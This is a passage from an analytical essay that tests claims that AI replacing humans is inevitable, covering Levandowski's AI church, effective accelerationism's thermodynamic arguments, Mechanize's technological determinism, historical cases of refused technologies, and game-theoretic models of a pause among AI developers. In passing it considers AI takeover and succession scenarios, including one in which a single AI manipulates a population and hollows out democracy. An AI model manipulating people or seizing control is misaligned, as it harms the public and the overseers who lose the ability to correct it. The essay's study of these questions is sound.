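Levandowski dissolved the church at the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). He gave its remaining money, a little over $170,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and said that the Black Lives Matter movement had inspired him. Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down* reported that he still supported the church's mission. A judge had sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving the church and claimed that a "couple thousand people" had joined him.

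### Joining the winner

Altman and Levandowski both argue that because AI is going to win, people should side with it while that still makes a difference. Politicians use the same argument when they tell party delegates to back the front-runner early because only early supporters will get jobs. This is good advice if the front-runner really can't lose, but if the race is still open, the delegates who follow it are the reason the front-runner wins.

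Some invented numbers show how much depends on the chance of winning. Give a future in which people keep control a score of 100, one run by a friendly successor 40, and one run by a successor that resents them 10. If resistance has a probability *p* of working, people who resist can expect

100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

and people who join can expect 40. Resisting is better whenever *p* is more than a third. When *p* is zero, joining is always better, which is why the advice depends so heavily on inevitability. Other scores would move the threshold, and someone who gave the friendly successor more than 100 would join whatever the odds.

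Those sums treat humanity as a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that 10,000 engineers have the skills to build superhuman AI, that resistance has a 60 per cent chance of working if they all refuse, and that each one who joins lowers that chance by 0.006 percentage points. Suppose too that the successor treats each engineer according to what he or she did. An engineer who joins while the rest refuse loses less than a hundredth of a point from the lower odds, but gets 40 instead of 10 if resistance fails, which is worth about 12 points on average. Every engineer has the same reason to join, but if they all do, resistance has no chance and each gets 40, compared with the 64 each could have expected if all had refused.

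Each engineer has a reason to help build the AI, even though they all end up worse off if everyone does. The advice to help early also becomes less useful as more people follow it, because an AI can't favour its early helpers over others once everyone has helped.

Levandowski told Harris that "the idea needs to spread before the technology" and that believers should convert their friends. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses his church as an example of how humanity might hand over the choice of its own goals, and warns that a similar ideology could soon catch on. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, has a less dramatic worry, that many people are getting used to the push to digitise everything, including themselves.

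Altman's post does less damage in this respect because he also asked for worldwide coordination, which the engineers in the example lack. He wanted it to manage the merge, but governments that could agree on how billions of people should join with machines could probably agree on other things too, including whether to build the machines yet.

Levandowski's warning about chains is more harmful. Restrictions on AI are most likely to work while the systems are still weaker than the people restricting them, and his advice would have people give up the restrictions at that stage for fear of offending the AI. His advice to bring an AI up carefully is better, since that would be worth doing whether or not people could keep control of it. As the Gizmodo article points out, though, people who bring up a difficult child also set limits, and they don't worship it. The grudge he feared could arise only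 if people built a superhuman AI, tried to control it and failed, so they could also avoid it by agreeing not to build one and keeping to the agreement.

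## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to thermodynamics

Altman and Levandowski advised people to side with AI because it was going to win. Effective accelerationists want people to help it arrive sooner, and they base their confidence on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Their movement, usually written e/acc, began with Guillaume Verdon, a physicist from Montreal who worked on quantum computing at Google and posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos". He introduced it in a tweet in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a reply to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. Verdon recalled that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruism and AI safety, in an audio chat transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

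That summer Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out what they called a "physics-first view" of the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They wrote that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. They considered it "practically impossible" for anyone to control such a complex process accurately from above. They also wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". At about the same time Verdon founded Extropic, which designs computer chips based on thermodynamics. In 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that progress was inevitable because it was tied to the second law of thermodynamics, and that "you don't actually have the power to stop" it.

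### Entropy and England's hypothesis

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of an object's particles would look the same from the outside. If a box holds 100 gas molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The gas spreads out because nearly all the possible arrangements are spread out. The second law of thermodynamics generalises this to any isolated system, whose total entropy almost never falls.

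Living things are highly ordered, but the Earth isn't isolated. It receives sunlight from a surface at about 6,000 kelvin and radiates the same amount of energy back into space at about 288 kelvin, with roughly twenty times the entropy. Plants and animals can therefore build orderly bodies while total entropy keeps rising. Free energy is energy that can still do work, and a system dissipates it by turning it into waste heat.

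The physicist Jeremy England wanted to know which arrangements matter tends to fall into when something keeps supplying it with free energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs his derivation. It starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

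P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(entropy produced)

A 170-gram billiard ball rolling at 2 metres a second has 0.34 joules of energy. When friction stops it at room temperature, the entropy produced is about 8 × 10¹⁹ in the units of the formula. The chance that the cloth will return the heat and send the ball back is one in e raised to that power, so nobody has ever seen it happen. A change that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very hard to undo.

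England then compared two states, B and C, that the same system might reach from the same start in the same time. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is a sum of four differences between B and C:

ln(P(B) / P(C)) = closeness to equilibrium + ease of reversal + average dissipation − spread of dissipation

If the other three terms are equal, the system is more likely to end up in the state it reaches by dissipating more energy. England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation is that driven matter therefore tends to settle into forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating energy. A colony of algae in a sunlit dish is one example.

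### From algae to AI

Verdon and his co-author build a long chain on this.

1. Matter adapts to capture free energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Life replicates because more copies burn more energy.
3. Intelligence evolves because it helps organisms find energy.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones.
5. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, so intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies to reach it.
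6. People should help this process along instead of slowing it down.

The argument's problems begin with its first step. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, recorded in December 2023, Verdon says that paths which dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely". This accounts for only one of the four terms, average dissipation. Suppose B leads C by 5 on that term, trails by 8 on ease of reversal and is level on the other two. The sum is −3, so C is about twenty times likelier even though B dissipates more. For a planet, nobody can calculate the other terms without already knowing its chemistry and biology in detail.

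England's formula also applies only to systems with an outside source of useful energy. The Earth has the Sun, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the formula can't show what the universe "wants".

Dissipation does little to explain life. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out, a tree turns sunlight into heat, but so would bare soil in its place. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it intercepts about as much sunlight, and it dissipates all of it without any life. Verdon told Fridman that a person produces far more heat than a rock of the same mass. But most of that heat comes from food, and the sunlight that grew the food would have warmed the ground anyway.

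The links about life and intelligence have a more ordinary problem, which is that natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and they often do so by saving energy. Some cave fish have lost their eyes, probably in part because eyes use a lot of energy. Intelligence is one way of getting energy, but most living things don't rely on it, including plants, which make up about four-fifths of all living matter and have no brains.

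The two authors base their argument about markets on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 20 per cent a year and half shrink by 20 per cent, so the industry's total size stays the same. After a year the growing firms make up 60 per cent of the industry, and if both groups keep the same rates, it grows by 4 per cent the next year. With rates of 40 per cent, it would grow by 16 per cent. This is a fair argument for letting people try many things, but it assumes that others survive when some fail. An AI that killed everyone would leave no population for selection to improve.

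Hsu raised a version of this objection with Verdon, saying that Verdon's opponents would accept as much variety as possible if the risk to humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that anyone who cuts off the extreme outcomes also loses the breakthroughs. That is sometimes true, but countries have banned nerve gas without losing the pharmaceutical industry. The disagreement is about whether regulators could tell dangerous AI experiments from useful ones, which Fisher's theorem does not address.

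### Which futures the second law rules out

The second law of thermodynamics is not a reason to expect AIs to take over the galaxy. Entropy would rise if they did, but it would also rise if elected governments used AI as a tool for the next million years, or if a war wiped out both humans and AIs.

If the universe did favor entropy, it would probably favor black holes, which hold vastly more of it than all the stars. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calculates that dropping a supply of nutrients into a black hole would produce far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, no matter how long they kept dividing.

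Verdon's answer is that e/acc seeks to capture free energy, not to produce entropy. He gave it in a debate with Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, published as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to trigger false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy level, releasing energy and destroying everything in its path. Verdon obviously doesn't want that, so he must care about what the energy is for, which a measure of energy leaves out.

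His preferred measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A civilisation reaches the first level when it uses as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, about 8,700 times what humanity uses now. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, that would take about 460 years, and at 1 per cent about 910. The date therefore depends on how fast people choose to increase their energy use. A civilisation could reach the first level with humans in charge, machines in charge or the two sharing control.

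Verdon sometimes qualifies this claim. He told Fridman, "We're not on stiff rails," and called it a statistical statement about the future. He then compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether or not they believe in it. But gravity still leaves people choices, such as where to build a dam.

He also refused to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone, saying that civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to predict in such detail. That may be right, but the same objection applies equally to predicting that civilisation will grow. He made an exception for growth because he considers the laws of physics the only reliable starting point, but those laws don't settle whether civilisation will grow.

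### Why promote the inevitable?

Effective accelerationism has a manifesto and a founder who says he can send a hundred tweets a day. If physics guarantees acceleration, it is hard to see why anyone needs to promote it.

Verdon's best answer is that people's beliefs are part of the process. He calls pessimism "hyperstitious", meaning that it helps bring about the future it describes, and he thinks the same of optimism. This is coherent. An economist can predict that heat pump sales will rise, even though the rise depends partly on the people selling them. But a government could prove the prediction wrong by banning heat pumps. If e/acc works in the same way, acceleration is likely only as long as enough people want it, and the inevitability premise is false.

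He gave Hsu a different answer, that the destination is fixed but people can avoid harming themselves on the way. That is a reason to care about the route, and the best route might be a slow one. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a century's delay would lose one part in 50 million of the energy that e/acc hopes to capture. If the delay improved humanity's chance of getting that far by even one in a thousand, the gain would far outweigh the loss.

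Verdon thinks slowing down has its own dangers. When Hsu asked him for a nightmare scenario, he described one in which worried people create a world government, which takes over the top research laboratories and bans everyone else from using AI. A single AI manipulates the population, democracy becomes an illusion and progress stops. Eventually an asteroid arrives that a more advanced civilisation could have deflected. Asteroids of the size that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so they are a poor reason to hurry. The fear of tyranny is much more serious, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

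The scenario is also hard to reconcile with the claim that "you don't actually have the power to stop progress", since the people in it stop progress until they die. Verdon could reply that intelligence would keep spreading from another planet. That would preserve his claim about a cosmic tendency, but the claim would no longer be a prediction about humans or any AI they build.

He seems to think the movement has already made a difference. He told Hsu's colleague John Greer that he had wanted to keep governments from over-regulating AI, and that "we won, right? At least for now." In his view the world is "way more steerable than you think". If a few anonymous accounts could help push it towards faster AI, their opponents can presumably influence its direction too.

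Verdon, who uses the slogan "accelerate or die", mostly argues that slowing down would fail because of rivalry, as Sutton and Schmidhuber do. This argument supports only weak inevitability. He came closer to claiming strong inevitability when Greer asked about a pause agreed between the United States and China. Verdon said that "secretly they wouldn't pause" because they had too much to gain. This claim can be checked by finding out whether inspectors could catch either country breaking the agreement.

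### Human flourishing and machines without humans

Verdon has said several times that he wants people to do well. He told Fridman that e/acc and effective altruism were both trying to "ensure humanity flourishes", though they measured progress differently. An earlier e/acc essay listed human flourishing among the movement's goals, alongside more energy, human-level AI and interstellar travel. Verdon thought the most likely future was one in which humans augment themselves with AI.

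Fridman raised an argument from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon answered that the market does the selecting and rewards AIs that are useful to people, much as people turned wolves into dogs. This is a reasonable account of the present, because people influence AI as customers, as they influenced wolves by controlling their food and breeding. But if AIs came to run most companies and do most of the buying, they would increasingly be selecting one another.

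His two aims are compatible as long as thriving humans are the best way to capture more energy. If machines alone could do it better, they would rank higher on his measure of progress. In the debate with Leahy, he briefly granted that energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. This concession matters because someone who also values people has a reason to slow down if speed endangers them.

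By 2026 he was talking about a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other. He had come to a conference in Berkeley hoping to argue in person with his opponents, many of whom work there. Yet he also told Hsu that humans who stay as they are will gradually die out. He expected some people to change their genes, others to merge with machines and some machines to be "completely unanchored from humans", and he said he was at peace with all of it. His forecast leaves open which of these groups would hold power.

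Like Faggella, other accelerationists make their case without claiming that replacement is inevitable. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a pseudonymous writer puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30 per cent and is content with that.

Verdon told Greer that he used to want no central control but now thinks some balance is necessary. He still opposes regulating AI until people understand the technology better, but he could imagine a regulator with very few powers, like a central bank that sets a single interest rate. If the regulator's one power were over the pace of AI, it could use that power to slow development, just as a central bank can raise its rate as well as lower it.

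## Mechanize and the history of technologies that were refused

The founders of the company Mechanize base their case for inevitability on history rather than on physics, as Verdon does. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil started Mechanize in 2025 to automate work. It builds simulated tasks for training AI models, which earn a reward when a program confirms that their answer is right. According to Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering*, a shortage of realistic tasks will soon hold AI back, and the company wants to end that shortage to speed up "progress toward a fully automated economy".

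That October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *The future of AI is already written* that machines will inevitably take over virtually all human jobs. The essay is about full automation, not AI succession, but it offers historical evidence that people can't refuse a powerful technology, while the other advocates mostly just assert this. If history does support that claim, it also supports the premise that AI will inevitably replace humans.

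The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but not stop it. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the path of technology. The founders hold a strong version of this view. They expect people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

### Inventions made twice

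In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out how to make aluminium by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed a special explanation. They conclude that inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites exist. Their AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available.

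Simultaneous invention is common, and it's good evidence that no single inventor is essential. Suppose ten laboratories are working on the same problem, and each has a 30 per cent chance of solving it this year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The figure falls to 96 per cent if one laboratory drops out for reasons of conscience, and to zero if all ten do. Hall and Héroult are an example of the first case, since either of them could have quit and the world would still have had cheap aluminium. Their example isn't evidence about the second case, because nobody tried to get every country to give up aluminium. Simultaneous invention therefore supports weak inevitability but has almost no bearing on strong inevitability.

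Inventions do not always follow quickly either. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives some examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In one, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, so there was an incentive to develop one. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a slower case in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). People had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device for sending the thread across the loom, in 1733. Both inventions did arrive, so these delays are not evidence against the claim that inventions come eventually.

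### Aztecs and wheels

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional armies. They compare this to the eyes of octopuses and humans, which evolved separately and work in much the same way. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

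The longest published reply to the essay is *Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs. Drago named the essay's outlook after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He notes that people in ancient Mexico made wheeled toys but never carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart, but a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. The Incas did have llamas, but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. The Maya built a raised, paved road more than sixty miles long and had no wheeled vehicles to use on it.

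A determinist can answer that wheeled transport reached Mexico eventually. Drago objects that a theory which allows any amount of delay can never be wrong, and that importing an invention isn't the same as making it. A better answer is that the wheel arrived through conquest. The Spanish brought smallpox, but they also had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and within two years they had conquered a society that had none of these. On this view societies needn't converge at all, because the ones with better technology defeat the others. That is a serious argument against refusing a technology alone, but it doesn't apply to a refusal that includes all the rivals, since none of them would then have the technology to use against the others.

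Some determinists would exclude the Aztecs and Incas from the evidence. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought that the path of technology became much more predictable once markets guided it. Maas replies in *No True Scotland* that nobody has found a principled way to decide which societies are modern enough to count. Barnett and colleagues also rely on evidence from the sixteenth century themselves, so they can hardly dismiss it.

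Clancy takes a middle position in *Are Technologies Inevitable*. He suspects that the major technologies would eventually appear if history ran again, but that people can do a lot to change their timing, order and details. *Human agency at stake*, a reply to the essay on LessWrong, agrees that determinism leaves room for accidents of history. This seems about right, and order can matter as much as the final result. Drago observes that people can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows. Whether people stay in charge of very capable AI may depend on whether they learn to control it before they build it.

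### Bans that failed and projects that people dropped

The essay's central historical claim is that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Its examples include Catholic monarchies that licensed and censored printing presses in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years.

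Each of these governments wanted to keep the technology and control what other people did with it, rather than refuse it altogether. Britain had many of the machines it wouldn't export, Catholic kings had many books printed, and the American government used strong encryption itself. Their failures show how hard such control is, but they don't test whether everybody who could use a technology might agree to go without it.

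Grace and Maas have collected cases that come closer. Grace writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and lists valuable ones that people have slowed down over safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Maas adds weather weapons, radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because abandoned weapons are less well remembered than those that were built.

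Lists of this kind include some weak examples. Teller's bomb had no obvious use, since few targets would require one. Maas says electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries surely contributed. He also cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, which many historians describe as tight control rather than a ban. The restrictions lasted while Japan had no powerful enemy nearby, and the Japanese rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Maas has since gathered about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis.

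### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test because these weapons have no substitute. They say "many countries" developed them despite efforts to limit their spread.

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless test ban negotiations succeeded. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. There were about seven by 1975. There are nine now, with an estimated 12,187 warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

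Kennedy's forecast was conditional, and the condition changed when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed a partial test ban that summer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The whole difference between nine and 25 can't be credited to agreements, since Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. But he understood the appeal of nuclear weapons, and he expected far more countries to acquire them than did.

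About two-thirds of the countries that considered building nuclear weapons never acquired them. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate* counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that started a weapons programme and ten that acquired weapons. Seven of the 17 ended their programmes without a usable weapon, and South Africa, one of the ten that acquired weapons, later dismantled its arsenal.

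Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody refused the first bomb. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a weapon six and a half years later. The treaties limited how far the bomb spread, but if one superintelligent AI is enough to take over, limiting the spread to nine would be no use at all. Suppose that five companies could build such an AI, and that each is as likely to hold back as those 31 countries were. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is

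(21 / 31)⁵ ≈ 14%

A treaty is meant to make such decisions depend on each other, so that each party holds back because the others do. The sum still shows how much more an AI agreement would have to achieve than the nuclear one has.

Many of the countries that went without nuclear weapons also had a substitute, because the United States had promised to defend them with its own. The restraint has lasted for decades, but it has to be maintained. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, would like French and British nuclear protection in addition to American protection. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document.

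### Cloning and gene-edited children

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that it is weak evidence about AI because a country would wait decades for any advantage from it. This is a good point, since a government that had cloned its best physicists in 2000 would now have 26-year-olds who might not have chosen physics.

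Editing embryos' genes, which makes changes the child can pass on, should be a harder test, because parents who carry a serious disease would benefit as soon as they had a healthy child. Only one scientist is publicly known to have done it. *Build-A-Baby* recounts that He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twin girls in China in 2018, and that a third child was born to another mother. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, though they never formally agreed not to and it might make them more competitive.

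That restraint is now under commercial pressure. Undark (2026) named three start-ups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March, according to its co-founder Cathy Tie. By September, Tie was running another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described the company as trying to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. A reporter told the public radio station KQED that a third start-up, Preventive, was exploring places such as the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Three scientific and industry bodies repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (ISCT, 2025).

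The record so far may be better evidence of caution about an unsafe procedure than of an ability to refuse a useful one. In a new study at Columbia University, researchers wrote that clinical use of embryo editing "remains premature", according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Most couples who carry a genetic disease also have an alternative, since doctors can test several embryos and implant a healthy one. A stronger test of whether people will refuse editing will come if it becomes safe and offers something that embryo testing can't.

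### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The best historical evidence for Mechanize's side is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the essay doesn't mention. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

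AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* gives Soviet germ weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider wrong. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years, which is a precedent for Verdon's prediction that the United States and China would secretly break a pause on AI. But the convention had no inspectors, so the case is a strong argument against relying on promises and a weaker one against agreements that somebody can check, which is the kind people have proposed for limiting AI.

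The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969 and didn't lose the Cold War as a result. Germ weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, so the Soviet Union gained little it could use by cheating. But a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage before anyone found out.

### How tempting AI is

Most of the refused technologies offered gains that were small, slow or available in some other way. Barnett and colleagues likewise say that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Drago complains that this reasoning makes their theory untestable, because they can always say that a refused technology wasn't important enough. The complaint is fair unless somebody measures how tempting a technology was independently of whether people refused it.

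Geoengineering means cooling the planet deliberately, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. A country that received only 2 per cent of the lowest benefit would gain $20 billion a year, twice the highest cost estimate. Yet nobody has done it on any scale, and opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments. This is the clearest case of people forgoing a very large and unusual benefit. However, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates those benefits to the middle of the century, so most of the incentive to use geoengineering is still to come.

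AI Impacts also studied human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought forward the Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. AI Impacts thinks the biggest weakness in its evidence is this kind of doubt about who would collect the gains.

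There is much less doubt about AI, because companies are already selling it. Maas noted in Verfassungsblog that governments found it easier to drop projects that were far from finished and had nothing to sell in the meantime, or that belonged to a single institution. An atomic aeroplane could earn nothing until it flew, whereas each improvement in AI gives its makers a better product. Maas was probably right to conclude that AI would be harder to restrain than many of the technologies on his list.

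The gains depend on the AI staying under control, however. Grace argues that if a machine would probably ruin whoever built it, then there is no more reason to build it than a machine that spreads caviar on roads. Say that a company expects to gain 100 if its AI stays under control and to lose 1,000 if it doesn't. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below

100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

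A company will go ahead if it puts the danger at 5 per cent, but not if it puts it at 15 per cent. Grace accepts that companies might misjudge the danger, or might not care about losses that arrive much later. But the essay treats economic incentives as "unavoidable", even though they depend partly on people's beliefs about the risks, which evidence can change.

History therefore gives good reason to think that refusing AI would be unusually difficult. It doesn't show that a joint refusal would fail, because countries have refused large advantages before and have never tried to refuse one quite like AI.

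### "The only real choice"

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the "only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. But in the same essay they give a third option, writing that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. They later argue that delaying automation would be a mistake, which suggests that it could be delayed.

Mechanize's founders want to hurry because they expect automation to bring great wealth, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Those would be reasons to welcome automation even if people were free to refuse it, so the essay's case for acceptance doesn't rest on inevitability alone. But Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize expects people to live on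 investments, government support or charity instead. They would then depend on whoever controlled the machines. This is the most likely way for full automation to lead to AI succession, although showing that the machines would end up controlling themselves would take a further argument.

The essay also says that a cleaner who uses a tool still has to be there, while a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any human cleaners. This is a good reason to expect robot cleaners, but it applies less well to jobs in which customers want a person. People still pay to watch professional chess players, for example, decades after computers became better at the game. Drago, whose company builds AI to work on behalf of individual users, thinks tools that help workers could compete for a long time, though he admits he can't guarantee it. He compares them to solar panels,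 which governments subsidised when they were too expensive to sell and which became cheap as factories made more of them.

The last line of the essay invites software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks Mechanize needs engineers to believe its argument because there are so few good ones. His evidence is that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and, when he said no, reportedly added another 500 million. Meta evidently either didn't think somebody else would make the same discoveries at about the same time or wasn't prepared to wait for them.

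## Whether AI developers and states could agree to stop

Sutton says that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and Schmidhuber says that rival countries want different things. Both are right, and these two points are enough to establish weak inevitability, because if Google closed its AI laboratories, no authority would close the others.

Strong inevitability needs more argument, because countries make agreements, and sometimes keep them, even with no authority above them. They can do so without sharing goals, just as two neighbours who dislike each other can agree not to play music after midnight because both want to sleep. Not every country would have to sign, since a country with no advanced chips couldn't break a moratorium even if it opposed one. Strong inevitability depends on whether the parties able to build superintelligence would keep racing whatever the others did.

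### Two developers

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the developer making the choice.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both pause, perhaps because an AI built in a hurry would be dangerous to its makers too. If *p* is the chance that the other pauses, a developer can expect

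pausing: 4*p*
racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

A developer expects to do better by pausing when *p*, its estimate of the chance that its rival will pause, is above two-thirds. At 75 per cent, it expects a payoff of 3 from pausing and 2.75 from racing, so it pauses. At 50 per cent, it expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. The technology and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the developer's estimate differs. If enough respected people tell both developers that the race is unstoppable, both will race and the prediction will seem correct, but each developer will get 2 when both could have paused and got 4.

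If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from pausing for any probability *p*. Even a developer who is certain that its rival will pause does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that comparison to the leading AI companies. Trusting the rival to pause doesn't remove the incentive to race, so an agreement would need enforcement.

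The enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the developers agree to pause, and inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheat early, after which both sides go back to racing. Cheating is then worth

5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q*

which is less than 4 once *q* is above a third. But if being the only one to build superintelligence is worth 20, the inspectors have to catch more than eight cheats in nine. An argument for strong inevitability therefore has to say how large the prize is and how good inspection could become, which Sutton and Schmidhuber don't do.

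The value of the prize also depends on how safe the developers think it is. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. A developer who shares that belief has less to gain from winning alone, and strong enough evidence of danger could turn the second version of the example back into the first.

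### Who would have to agree

More developers make a pause harder. Suppose there are five, that pausing is worth nothing if even one of the others races, and that each gives every other a 90 per cent chance of pausing. The chance that all four of the others pause is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

which is just under the two-thirds needed in the first version. All five race, although each thinks that every one of the others would very probably have held back. With fifty developers the figure is below 1 per cent. An agreement that takes effect only when everyone has signed would remove most of this risk, provided that each could see the others keeping to it.

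In the United States, an agreement to stop would need signatures from about five developers. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). China has several strong developers of its own, so a worldwide deal would need more signatures, but perhaps a dozen rather than hundreds.

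The hardware comes from even fewer places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments that wanted to know where new chips were going could start by watching a few factories. This concentration may not last, since China is building its own chip industry, partly because American export controls keep it from buying the best foreign chips.

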